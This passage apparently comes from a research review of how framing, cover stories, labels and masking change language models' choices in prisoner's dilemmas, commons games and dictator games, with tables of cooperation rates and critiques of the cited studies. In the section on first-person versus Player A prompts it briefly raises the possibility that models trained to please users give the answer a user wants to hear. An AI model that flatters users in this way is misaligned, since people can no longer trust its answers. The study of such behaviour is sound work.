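The competition frame lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points for GPT-4, 20 for GPT-3.5 and 17 for people. Engel and colleagues infer that the models were at least as sensitive to framing as people, and that GPT-4, the more capable model, was more sensitive than GPT-3.5. They also warn that the comparison with people is limited, because the people played only once, while in a repeated game one early defection can provoke many more. GPT-4's first round is a fairer match for the human figure. According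 to the statistical bounds in the appendix, its first-round cooperation was above 90% in the baseline and between 50 and 70% under competition, a drop of 20 to 50 points. That is still larger than the human drop, but perhaps not by much.

The frames also differ in more than wording. The competition version adds customers, whom the two players exploit if they cooperate. A model that chose option 2 there may have been selfish towards its rival or unwilling to fix prices. The final question changes too, from how many cents the model gives to the other player in the baseline and enemy prompts to which option it chooses in the competition prompt, so only the first two prompts present the decision as a gift.

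Engel and colleagues tested seven further frames, two of which help separate these readings. In a war version, cooperating meant that neither country used its army. In a procurement version, it meant agreeing with a rival firm on a high price to charge the government. The regression estimates imply that GPT-4 cooperated in about 99% of its choices in the war version and 37% in the procurement version. If hostile language in general had made GPT-4 defect, it should have defected often in the war version too. Instead, it defected often in the two versions where cooperation meant collusion at someone else's expense. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this pattern. The same estimates imply that it cooperated in about 55% of its choices in the war version, well below its rate under competition.

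These results are also hard to explain by expectations alone. Ellingsen's name effect disappeared when players moved in turn, yet people in the 2014 experiment cooperated less under the competition frame in a game with turns. The text about customers and monopoly profits may have changed what people thought was right, which a title alone may not do. In the experiments with models, nobody measured what either player expected, and expectations about later moves could have affected choices over the ten rounds.

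### When the other player is a person

To test whether the partner's identity matters, the same researchers paired GPT-4 as first mover with people as second movers. They ran about 100 pairs per frame in a Cologne laboratory in August 2023. The people earned real money and knew they were playing against an AI, and GPT-4's prompt said that its partner was human. The regression estimates imply these approximate cooperation rates over the ten rounds.

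| Frame | GPT-4 playing GPT-4 | GPT-4 playing a person | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.5% | 52% | 52% |
| Joint enemy | 75.6% | 67% | 55% |
| Competition | 41.2% | 54% | 48% |

GPT-4 had cooperated most under the baseline frame but now cooperated least under it, and the frames had no significant effect on the people. Engel and colleagues suggest that pairing a human with a machine is itself a frame, so powerful that it masks the effects of the others. They attribute the lower cooperation to distrust between humans and machines.

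A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 was reacting to how people played. It still cooperated at a fairly high rate in the first round, before the person had done anything, so the word "human" in its prompt probably had little effect by itself. But 41% of people in the baseline defected in that round, and GPT-4 retaliated, which lowered both sides' earnings. People who cooperated in the first round of the baseline went on to earn an average of 169 cents, while those who defected earned 102. First-round defection was rarest under the joint-enemy frame, at 32%, which may be why GPT-4 cooperated most there. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a prior distrust of humans from a reaction to how these humans played. A further experiment could do so by giving GPT-4 identical sequences of moves and changing only the description of who made them.

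### Kings, peasants and neutral identifiers

Names given to the players had little effect in an experiment from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles after each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In one version, three "peasants" may take up to $30 each. The "king" then sees what they took and may take everything left.

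A king who takes more scores higher in the short run. Each player's score for a round is a third of what that player took plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. If the king takes an extra $60, the king gains 20 but loses 15 because the pool is smaller, a net gain of 5, while each peasant loses 15. The king also risks destroying the pool and losing the earnings from every later round.

Models differed widely in this role. GPT-4o kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in all 5 runs, and o3 did so in 2 of 5. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini never did. As king, GPT-4o-mini took an average of 96% of what the peasants had left, compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

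The words "king" and "peasant" might have encouraged the greed, so Borah replaced them with neutral identifiers and reports no meaningful change. GPT-4o-mini still collapsed the pool in all 5 runs, and GPT-4o still sustained it in all 5. This is evidence against the title "king" having caused GPT-4o-mini's collapses. The test could have missed smaller effects, because pool survival is a yes-or-no measure and neither model's results could become more extreme. Borah's main runs also used a temperature of 0, so five runs may provide little more evidence than one.

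Labels may matter when a choice is open and the prompt gives the player little else to go on, which would reconcile these findings. In a one-shot game with a two-line description, "Community" may be the only clue to what the other player will do or what the experimenter considers normal. In the king game, the prompt already states who moves last and how much that player may take, so the title adds almost no information. No experiment described here tests this hypothesis directly, and two findings count against a simple version of it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved in opposite ways under the same rules, so the rules alone don't determine the outcome. The competition frame also had a large effect on GPT-4 across ten rounds with feedback, so a longer game doesn't necessarily remove the effect of a description.

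The hypothesis may work better if it is about what a label adds to the rest of the prompt. "King" repeats information about power that is already in the rules, while "exploit customers" introduces people who are not in the payoff table. A direct test would vary the titles and the rules separately, for example by giving the title "peasant" to the player who moves last and can take everything, in both a single round and a long game.

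## The same payoff table with different cover stories

A cover story changes far more of a prompt than a name like "Community Game" does. It gives the player a role, a goal and a relationship with the other player, and only the payoff table stays the same. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) combined each of five cover stories with four payoff tables to test whether the story or the table affected a model's choice more. Newer models have long since replaced the three they tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, but the results remain the usual starting point for work on cover stories.

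### Four games from the same four numbers

All four games use the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2. Only the assignment of the numbers to outcomes differs.

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Lone defector (T) | Lone cooperator (S) | Both defect (P) | Ordering | A selfish player's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | T > R > P > S | Always defect |
| Snowdrift (or chicken) | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | T > R > S > P | The opposite of the other player's choice |
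| Stag hunt | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | R > T > P > S | The same as the other player's choice |
| Prisoner's delight (or harmony) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | R > T > S > P | Always cooperate |

The prisoner's delight is a check on understanding. Cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, and it also benefits the other player, so neither a selfish nor a generous player has a reason to defect.

The five stories are a meeting between two chief executives, a summit between two countries, a negotiation over environmental rules between two industry leaders, a talk between teammates who both want a promotion, and a chat between two friends. The story went into the system prompt and the payoffs into the user prompt. Each model played each of the 20 combinations 300 times at a temperature of 0.8, for a total of 18,000 choices. With 300 runs per combination, gaps up to about 8 percentage points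 could be due to chance.

The prompt asked the models to think step by step but required them to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning first. Every story also called the options C and D, the letters game theorists use for cooperating and defecting, so a model trained on some game theory could have recognised the cooperative option in any of them.

Lorè and Heydari published the cooperation rates as charts. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the values for two of the five stories off those charts, so the figures below are approximate.

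| Model | Game | Chief executives | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Snowdrift | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | Stag hunt | 17% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | Prisoner's delight | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Snowdrift | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Stag hunt | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | Prisoner's delight | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2 | Prisoner's dilemma | 3% | 91% |
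| LLaMA-2 | Snowdrift | 14% | 93% |
| LLaMA-2 | Stag hunt | 57% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2 | Prisoner's delight | 86% | 100% |

GPT-4 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when the cover story cast it as a chief executive, but almost always did when it was cast as a friend. GPT-3.5's choices varied much less with the story, but it also defected in most runs of the prisoner's delight, where cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain one of these defections, it wrote that 2 points were more than 3.

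### Did GPT-4 follow the structure of the game?

To compare the influence of games and stories, Lorè and Heydari fitted a separate regression for each model, predicting its choice from the game and the story, then refitted it with every possible subset of these factors. A factor's importance score is how much the fit improves, on average, when the factor is added. For GPT-4, the scores in their table average about 0.16 for the games and 0.05 for the stories. For LLaMA-2, the averages are 0.06 and 0.05. For GPT-3.5, the stories score higher than the games, but all the scores are tiny because the model mostly defected whatever the prompt contained. Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-4 gives more weight to the structure of the game than to the story.

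That conclusion depends on which stories went into the average. The friends story alone scores 0.161 for GPT-4, higher than the scores for three of the four games. The other four stories, which all involve colleagues or counterparts pursuing their own advantage, score between 0.015 and 0.032. With two friendly stories and three competitive ones, GPT-4 would probably have appeared much less sensitive to the games' structure. More accurately, its choices depended on the payoffs in the four competitive stories and hardly at all in the friends story. Lorè and Heydari write that the friends story never fully erased the differences between games, but the remaining differences were about one percentage point and not statistically significant.

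They also have a reservation about GPT-4 in the competitive stories, where it seemed to sort the four games only by whether T or R was larger. It mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift and mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight. LLaMA-2 cooperated at a different rate in each game in three of the stories, which they take as a sign of a finer understanding. In its explanations, GPT-4 also tended to call every game a prisoner's dilemma, including a stag hunt in which it then cooperated.

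GPT-4's choices are weaker evidence of crude reasoning than they seem. Suppose a selfish player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. In the stag hunt, cooperating is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and defecting 5p + 3(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 1/6. In snowdrift, cooperating is worth 5p + 3(1 − p) and defecting 10p + 2(1 − p), so defecting is better above the same threshold. A selfish player who puts p above 1/6 therefore cooperates in the stag hunt and the delight and defects in the other two games. GPT-4 does the same, so with these payoffs its choices can't show whether it compared T with R or worked out the best reply. LLaMA-2's choices vary more finely between games, but they include defecting in 14% of delight games when playing as a chief executive, which is a mistake by either method.

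Current models do better on the delight game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues used the game to check whether models that play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma in a plausible way also understand what makes it a dilemma. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o showed signs of following surface patterns. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length before answering, cooperated almost uniformly in the delight game. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The comparison covers only the prisoner's dilemma and the delight game, the two ends of the range, and not the stag hunt or snowdrift.

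### A robustness score

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues wanted a single number for how well a model's choices withstand a change of story. Let p and q be a model's cooperation rates in the same game under two stories, and let m be their average. The score is

R = 1 − D(p, q) / log 2, where D(p, q) = ½ K(p, m) + ½ K(q, m)

and K(p, m) = p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when the cooperation rates are equal and log 2 when the model always cooperates under one story and never under the other, so R runs from 1 (no change) to 0 (complete reversal). With more than two stories, the formula uses the most distant pair. Adding stories can therefore lower a model's score but never raise it, and scores from different sets of stories aren't comparable.

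Moderate shifts lower the score only slightly. GPT-3.5's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 9% to 32% between the two stories, and its score for that game works out to about 0.94. GPT-4's cooperation rose from 0% to 99%, which gives a score of about 0.05.

The published scores are higher than the data imply. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models. They read the rates for the chief-executive and friends stories from the charts, then reduced every effect by 30%, which can be undone by dividing by 0.7. They call the reduction a conservative stress test and say that 30% is not an estimate of the error in reading the charts. The paper gives no other reason for choosing 30% over 10% or 50%.

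| Model | Published score | Score without shrinkage | Published rise in cooperation | Rise without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 15 points | 22 points |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 38 points | 54 points |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 39 points | 56 points |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.69 | 31 points | 44 points |

The narrow confidence intervals around the published figures (0.774 to 0.790 for the pooled score) account only for chance variation between runs, not for errors in reading the charts. They are also centred on values that the shrinkage has shifted. The scores can't be used to judge current models, because all the data come from the 2023 experiment.

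GPT-3.5 has the best robustness score, although it played worst. A model that chose by coin toss in every game would score a perfect 1. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues recognise this and present robustness as a measure to report alongside competence, not instead of it.

### What the friends story tells the player

The score counts any response to the cover story as a failure, but cover stories often carry social information, as the first section noted. A player may have good reason to treat a friend differently from a business rival, because friends usually meet again, care what happens to each other and expect loyalty.

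The prompts strengthen this objection because they also change the goal. The chief executive's goal is to choose the strategy that brings "the largest profit to your firm". The friend's goal is to pick the option that will be "most beneficial for your friendship and align with your personal values", and the story adds that both players want to preserve the friendship. This is a design-level change as defined in the first section, so a model that cooperates more after reading the friends story may just be following instructions.

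Whether GPT-4 was wrong to cooperate with a friend depends on how strictly one reads the points. The friends prompt defines them as a subjective score for how well the outcome serves the friendship and the player's values, and the user prompt asks for the highest score. Read strictly, if defecting against a cooperative friend scores 10 and cooperating scores 5, defecting is better for everything the player cares about, including loyalty, and GPT-4 was wrong to cooperate. But this reading implies that letting a friend down is the best thing for the friendship, and it isn't obvious that a reader should trust the numbers when they conflict so badly with the story.

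The possibility of meeting again is also less clear than it seems. The prompt calls the decision a "one-time event", and Lorè and Heydari criticise GPT-4 for stressing the long-term relationship despite this. However, the phrase rules out a second round of the game, not the rest of the friendship, and the prompt itself mentions implications for the friendship. In its explanation, GPT-4 treated the single round as a reason to cooperate, because there would be no later chance to show trust. (It gave this explanation in a separate run, and it may not describe what produced the one-letter answers.)

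Caring about the friend's points can't easily explain the result by itself. Say a player values the friend's points at w times its own and thinks the friend will cooperate with probability p. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is better if

w > (1 + 4p) / (7 − 4p).

At p = 0.5, a player would choose to cooperate if it valued the friend's points at a little over 0.6 of its own. At p = 1, w has to exceed 5/3, so the player must value the friend's points more than its own. The threshold rises because the two players earn 12 points in total if one defects and only 10 if both cooperate. A player who values both players' points equally and is sure the friend will cooperate would therefore defect. GPT-4's near-total cooperation looks more like a rule against exploiting friends, a dislike of unequal outcomes, or obedience to the stated goal than like concern for the friend's points.

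A better test of description invariance is to compare stories that give the player similar goals and relationships. The chief executives and the national delegates both have "neutral relationships" with their counterparts and seek the largest gain for their own side. GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma much the same way in these two stories. LLaMA-2 defected more often as a chief executive than as a delegate in the other three games, though some of its differences between stories were small. So the comparison closest to a pure change of wording produced modest effects, while the large effects came from a story that changed both the relationship and the goal. To find out which change mattered, a researcher could give friends the profit goal and chief executives the friendship goal.

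### Thousands of generated stories

Five stories are too few to tell which features of a story matter. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, had Llama 3.3 70B write thousands of them around a single prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They varied three features:

- the topic, such as business, sport, or global politics in the 5th, 20th or 21st century (ten in all)
- the world, real or imaginary
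- the relationship between the players, who were allies, enemies or neutral

Each combination had 100 stories, for 6,000 in total. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, answered every story twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time. The prompt told them to consider only the situation described and disregard any future effects, which should reduce the influence of expecting to meet again.

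The relationship between the players still affected cooperation. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral players in 61% and with enemies in 44%. For Llama, the rates were 54%, 49% and 40%. The story's topic made a larger difference for some models. Llama, for example, cooperated in 26% of the sports stories and 75% of those about 21st-century global politics. Setting the story in a real or imaginary world made almost no difference on average, because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. In stories about 5th-century politics, for example, GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 98% of those set in the real world and 37% of those set in an imaginary one.

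Robinson and Burden measured how predictable these choices were by training a standard machine-learning classifier on 80% of the answers and testing it on the rest. The classifier received only the topic, the world, the relationship and the order of the options.

| Model | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | about 53% |
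| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | about 55% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | about 59% |

The last column is calculated from the overall cooperation rates. The four features help predict what a model will do, but for GPT-4o they improve on a blind guess by only about 11 points. A second classifier, given a numerical summary of each story's full text, did better, reaching 82% for Llama. That figure may be too high because each story appears twice in the data, and a random split would often put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

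Robinson and Burden attribute the variation to context, with the underlying game held fixed, but their published examples cast doubt on whether the game stayed the same. They had told the story writer not to state the payoffs, so most stories give the outcomes only in words, and the words don't always describe a prisoner's dilemma. In one story, the Roman and Sassanid empires each choose between building up the military and investing in the economy. Both get "moderate growth" if they both arm and also if they both invest, so mutual defection is no worse than mutual cooperation. In another, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden decide whether to endorse a US presidential candidate, and the story never says what a leader gains by staying neutral while the other endorses. A story about Apple and Google, by contrast, includes the exact numbers. Some of the difference between topics may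 therefore come from differences between the games rather than from framing.

### Stories with checked payoffs

The scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* are better controlled. GPT-5.1 wrote each one with numerical payoffs for every outcome, and 99.7% of them passed an automated check that the payoffs were in the right order. To test whether the prose was also clear, two people classified 30 scenarios from the text alone, and they agreed with each other on 26. The set includes 490 prisoner's dilemmas about AI risks, such as whether a defence minister should accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice.

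Across 15 models, two copies of the same model both cooperated in 47% of these stories on average. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Adding payoff numbers to the stories had a smaller effect. It lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by 10.6 points across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, mostly because of large drops in the GPT-5 family and a few other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o barely changed.

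Removing the story removes information as well as wording. In the weapons scenario, an arms race also endangers people who aren't players, and the payoff table leaves them out. A model that limits weapons in the story and defects in the bare game could be acting on the same concern for others both times. But the missing information can't explain why models that read identical stories behaved so differently. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5.2 in 59% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. The effect of a cover story depends on the model, so results from one model are weak evidence of how another will behave.

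*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to changing only the story. In its public goods game, players choose between a group that can punish free riders and one that can't. An alternative prompt kept the rules but described the players as community members investing in a local project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original prompt and 94.0% under the story, though it had almost no room to rise. For o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024, the share of free riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The researchers conclude that the story did not significantly alter the core behaviours, since o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama. But o1-mini's drop of nearly 24 percentage points is larger than the gap between people's cooperation under the "Community" and "Wall Street" names in most of the experiments described earlier.

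## A dictator game disguised as a currency trade

The cover stories in Lorè and Heydari's experiment left the game easy to recognize, with options called C and D and payoffs in points. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tried to hide the dictator game by rewriting it as different-looking problems with the same payoff structure, a technique they call masking. Their main example is a currency trade.

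They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight have between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and the other two are larger Llama 4 models. They left out commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude because outsiders can't run them independently.

### The game without a mask

Player A offers Player B a share p of a pot of money. If B accepts, B gets p and A keeps the rest. If B rejects, B gets nothing and A keeps the whole pot. Unlike the recipient in the usual dictator game, B can respond, but a rejection costs A nothing, so a selfish A still offers zero.

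The prompt came in three versions:

- **First person.** The user writes that a pot "must be divided between us", and the model chooses the share to offer "to me".
- **Player A.** The prompt describes a bargaining game between two players and adds, "You are Player A."
- **Adviser.** The description is the same, but the model has to help Player A choose. The prompt also says that Player A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points".

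The researchers also varied the size of the pot and whether the prompt asked for a rationale. They collected 120 answers from most models, so about 40 per version, and fitted this regression for each model:

offer = a + b₁ × (first person) + b₂ × (Player A) + c × pot + d × (rationale requested).

The first-person term is 1 for a first-person prompt and 0 otherwise, and the Player A term works the same way, so the constant a is the predicted offer for an adviser. For Mistral Small 3.1, a is 0.008, b₁ is 0.151 and b₂ is 0.429, which gives predicted offers of 0.8% of the pot as an adviser, 15.9% in the first person (a + b₁) and 43.7% as Player A (a + b₂). The same calculation gives the following offers for all ten models, without a rationale and leaving out the tiny pot term.

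| Model | Adviser | First person | Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

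Pot size barely mattered, and asking for a rationale changed the average offer by 6 percentage points at most. Several models' offers cluster near zero and near one half, so Mistral Small 3.1's 16% average may come from a mix of zeros and even splits, with few offers near 16%.

A second game makes it unlikely that Gemma 3 always answers zero. In what Cook and colleagues call the pie game, Player A divides the pot into two accounts and Player B picks one. B will take the larger account, so even a selfish A should split the pot equally. Gemma 3's predicted division was between 46% and 50% in all three versions, which suggests it was responding to the rules in both games.

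### Player or adviser

The largest differences in the table are between advising Player A and being Player A, but they are little evidence of how wording affects choices. The prompt changes both the model's role and its stated goal, which is a design-level change. An adviser who would share their own money may still recommend giving nothing because that serves the client, especially when the prompt has just said what the client wants. Llama 4 Scout can therefore offer 45% as Player A and recommend 1% as an adviser without violating description invariance.

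OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 are harder to explain. They advised giving away about half the pot even though the prompt told them to maximise the client's points. Either they put fairness above the client's goal or they misunderstood the game. OLMo 2's average of 53% may partly reflect misunderstanding, because fairness gives no reason to offer more than half. It may sometimes have treated p as the share Player A keeps.

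Comparing the first-person and Player A versions is fairer, because both make the model the dictator and neither states a goal. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 28 percentage points more as Player A than in the first person, and Mistral Small 3.2 offered 22 points more. Llama 4 Maverick offered 18 points less as Player A, and Llama 4 Scout's offers hardly changed. So wording affected some models a lot, but not in a consistent direction.

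Even these two versions differ in more than grammar. The recipient is the user in the first-person prompt and an anonymous Player B in the other. Cook and colleagues warn that models trained to please users may give the answer a user wants to hear. Here, that would mean offering the user more. Maverick's offers fit that prediction, but the two Mistral Small models offered the user less than they offered Player B. The Player A prompt also calls the situation "a bargaining game", which may itself suggest making an acceptable offer.

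*ABHBench* (2026), a moral test that casts the model as an android, offers a tighter comparison. The researchers rewrote its first-person prompts in the third person and kept the scenario, dialogue and choice labels word for word. This changed how often models chose to shoot, and the researchers conclude that third-person results can't substitute for first-person behaviour. The result supports treating perspective as a separate variable, although the test isn't an economic game.

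### From a pot of money to a currency position

The currency version replaces the parts of the dictator game one by one:

1. The pot becomes a $100,000 position in euros and dollars that a trader already holds.
2. Player B becomes an institutional buyer.
3. The offered share becomes a discount, p, at which the trader can sell the whole position to the buyer.
4. Rejection becomes an ordinary market sale. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the current price and receives the full $100,000.

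Suppose p is 20% in both versions and the pot is also $100,000.

| | Dictator game | Currency trade |
|---|---|---|
| Offer accepted | A keeps $80,000 and B gets $20,000 | The trader receives $80,000, and the buyer pays $80,000 for a position worth $100,000, a gain of $20,000 |
| Offer rejected | A keeps $100,000 and B gets nothing | The trader receives $100,000 and the buyer gains nothing |

The two versions have the same payoffs for every value of p, as long as the position is worth its market price to the buyer. The dictator and the trader each earn the most by choosing p = 0.

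However, the disguise adds a good deal of social information. In the original game, the pot belongs to nobody until the players divide it, but here the trader owns the position from the start. In the classroom dictator game described earlier, instructions that changed students' sense of who was entitled to the money also changed how much they gave. The buyer is also an institution, and few people would think an institution deserves a gift. Traders normally give a discount to make a sale, but this trader gains nothing from selling to this buyer. A model that would share a windfall with a person could therefore still decline to give a bank $20,000.

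The currency prompt also ends with a different question, about what "the trader" should choose, so the model is advising the trader rather than choosing for itself. The adviser version is therefore the best unmasked comparison, although the currency prompt doesn't state the trader's goal.

### Offers behind each mask

Cook and colleagues wrote several other masks. In one, the user has returned from Japan with yen and can sell them at a discount to an acquaintance or to a best friend who is moving there. In another, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent but would receive the full rent if the tenant refused and found a replacement. The rent story matches the dictator game less closely, because a tenant who moves out faces costs and trouble that Player B doesn't. In a third mask, which presents the same story from the tenant's side, the model predicts how large a reduction the landlord will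 offer, so its answer can't measure its own generosity.

Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the yen and currency trades. The appendix has regressions for five other models, which give these predicted offers.

| Model | Unmasked, adviser | Yen sold to an acquaintance | Landlord's rent cut | Currency trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% | 1–7% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% | 11–23% |
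| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% | 13–40% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 16% | 13–30% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

These figures again assume no request for a rationale. Each mask has only about 40 answers per model, half of them with a rationale. The last column is for a $100,000 position. It gives ranges because that regression uses the logarithm of the position's value and the paper doesn't state the base, so the two ends of each range come from using natural and base-10 logarithms. The rent figures leave out the effect of the rent's size, which lowered offers somewhat for three of the five models.

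According to the paper, offers generally move towards zero as the setting becomes more anonymous and the idea of dividing money becomes more abstract. OLMo 2 fits this pattern well. Its offers fell from about half the pot to almost nothing, even though the instruction to maximise the client's points was in the adviser prompt and not the currency prompt. In the yen trade, asking OLMo 2 for a rationale lowered its offer by a further 21 percentage points, to about 17%.

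Other models fit this pattern less well. Phi 4 offered as much in the yen trade as it did without a mask. Phi 4 Reasoning Plus may have offered more in the currency trade than in the yen trade, though the estimate is very imprecise. Gemma 3, which had offered nothing in any unmasked version, gave up about 13% of the rent. The results for the two Llama 4 models provide little evidence either way, because as advisers they already recommended 1% or 2% without a mask. Scout's offer fell from 45% as Player A to zero in the currency trade, but most or all of that drop could come from asking it for advice.

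### Social distance or an unfamiliar problem

Cook and colleagues give two explanations for the lower offers. One is greater social distance, meaning that the two parties know less about each other or have less of a personal connection. They cite human experiments, including Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) and Bohnet and Frey (1999), in which greater social distance weakened people's concern for others. An institutional buyer is more distant than a person sharing a pot with you.

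The yen trade tests the social distance explanation more directly than the currency trade, because its two versions differ only in who the buyer is. If social distance matters, a best friend should get a larger discount than an acquaintance, but no model treated the two significantly differently. Phi 4 Reasoning gave the best friend an estimated 2 points less, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so a large friendship effect is unlikely for that model. Gemma 3 offered nothing to either buyer. The explanation could still hold if models respond to the difference between a market and a shared pot but not to degrees of friendship. In that case it would be about the type of situation, and "social distance" would be a misleading name.

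Cook and colleagues' other explanation is that a masked game no longer resembles a textbook example. A model that recognises the dictator or ultimatum game may reproduce descriptions of human play from its training data, and people often offer substantial shares. As evidence, they cite the models' written reasoning, in which Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by appealing to game theory, "where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". The models' reasoning referred to this literature less in the masked versions. They conclude that masking works at least partly by steering models away from it, but they don't try to separate the two explanations.

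Knowledge of the literature doesn't always lead to generosity. Gemma 3 also referred to it, but to justify offering zero as the rational strategy. A model's stated reasons also may not be what produced its choice. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) asked twelve small open-weight models whether they recognised several standard games, and their answers predicted none of the behaviour he measured. He didn't use these masks, but his result is evidence against a simple link between recognising a game and playing it differently.

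A researcher could separate the explanations by varying the familiarity of the game and the social distance between players independently. One prompt could describe two close friends in an unfamiliar situation, and another could present the textbook game with an anonymous institution as Player B. The institution should still get a large share if recognition drives the generous offers, while the friend should get one if social distance matters more.

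The researchers also changed the models' behaviour by altering their internal activity. They gave each model pairs of currency-trade prompts that differed only in phrases such as "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable", and recorded how its activity differed. Adding this difference, known as a control vector, while a model played the unmasked game pushed offers towards zero or towards an even split, depending on the direction. So the internal difference between selfish and fair prompts in the currency trade also affects play in the unmasked game. The same intervention had only a slight effect in the currency trade. The researchers attribute this to social distance, but the recognition explanation would fit just as well.

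### A rejection that can't hurt the dictator

Cook and colleagues argue that any offer above zero must come from Player A's concern for Player B, because B's response can't hurt A. This holds only if the model understands the rule. The words "offer", "accept" and "reject" are typical of the ultimatum game, in which a rejection leaves both players with nothing, and some models reasoned as if they were playing it. Phi 4 wrote that low offers might "provoke negative feelings". Gemma 3 wrote, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", although a rejection would have given it the whole pot. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, stated the rule correctly but still aimed for an offer that both sides had an incentive to accept.

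In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that models' apparently altruistic offers in the real ultimatum game reflected the risk that the other player would refuse. This risk doesn't affect every model's offers. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten leading models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, and only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. If a model doesn't offer more when the other player can refuse, mistakenly treating a dictator game as one that allows refusal is unlikely to explain its generosity.

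Misreading the rule would also distort the paper's estimates of how much the models dislike inequality. With the pot set to 1, those estimates assume that an offer p of up to one half is worth

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

to the model, where α measures its dislike of keeping more than the other player. Raising the offer by 0.1 costs the model 0.1 and narrows the gap by 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if α is above ½. A model with a lower α should offer nothing, and one with a higher α should offer half. Converted from logarithms, the estimates of α run from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight models, against 0.17 for Maverick and a human figure of about 0.42. (Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied.) The researchers conclude that most models dislike inequality more than people do. But the estimates assume the model expects Player B to accept any offer. If a model offers half because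 it fears a rejection, the formula counts that fear as a dislike of inequality.

Masking may also have lowered offers by clearing up the misunderstanding. The currency prompt states explicitly that a trader whose offer fails will receive the full market price. A model that had been offering more to avoid rejection could therefore lower its offer without becoming less generous.

A simpler prompt would avoid the problem. In the *BehaviorBench* (2026) prompt, for example, the other player "simply receives your choice". Running both versions would show how much of the generosity comes from the accept-or-reject step.

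### Masks found by trial and error

The paper calls the masks "the product of substantial trial and error". That is reasonable for finding ways to steer a model, but it weakens the results as a measure of how much descriptions matter in general. If researchers try many descriptions and keep those that lower offers, their masks will lower offers even if most descriptions do little. Some of the effect may also be luck that wouldn't recur with new answers or new models.

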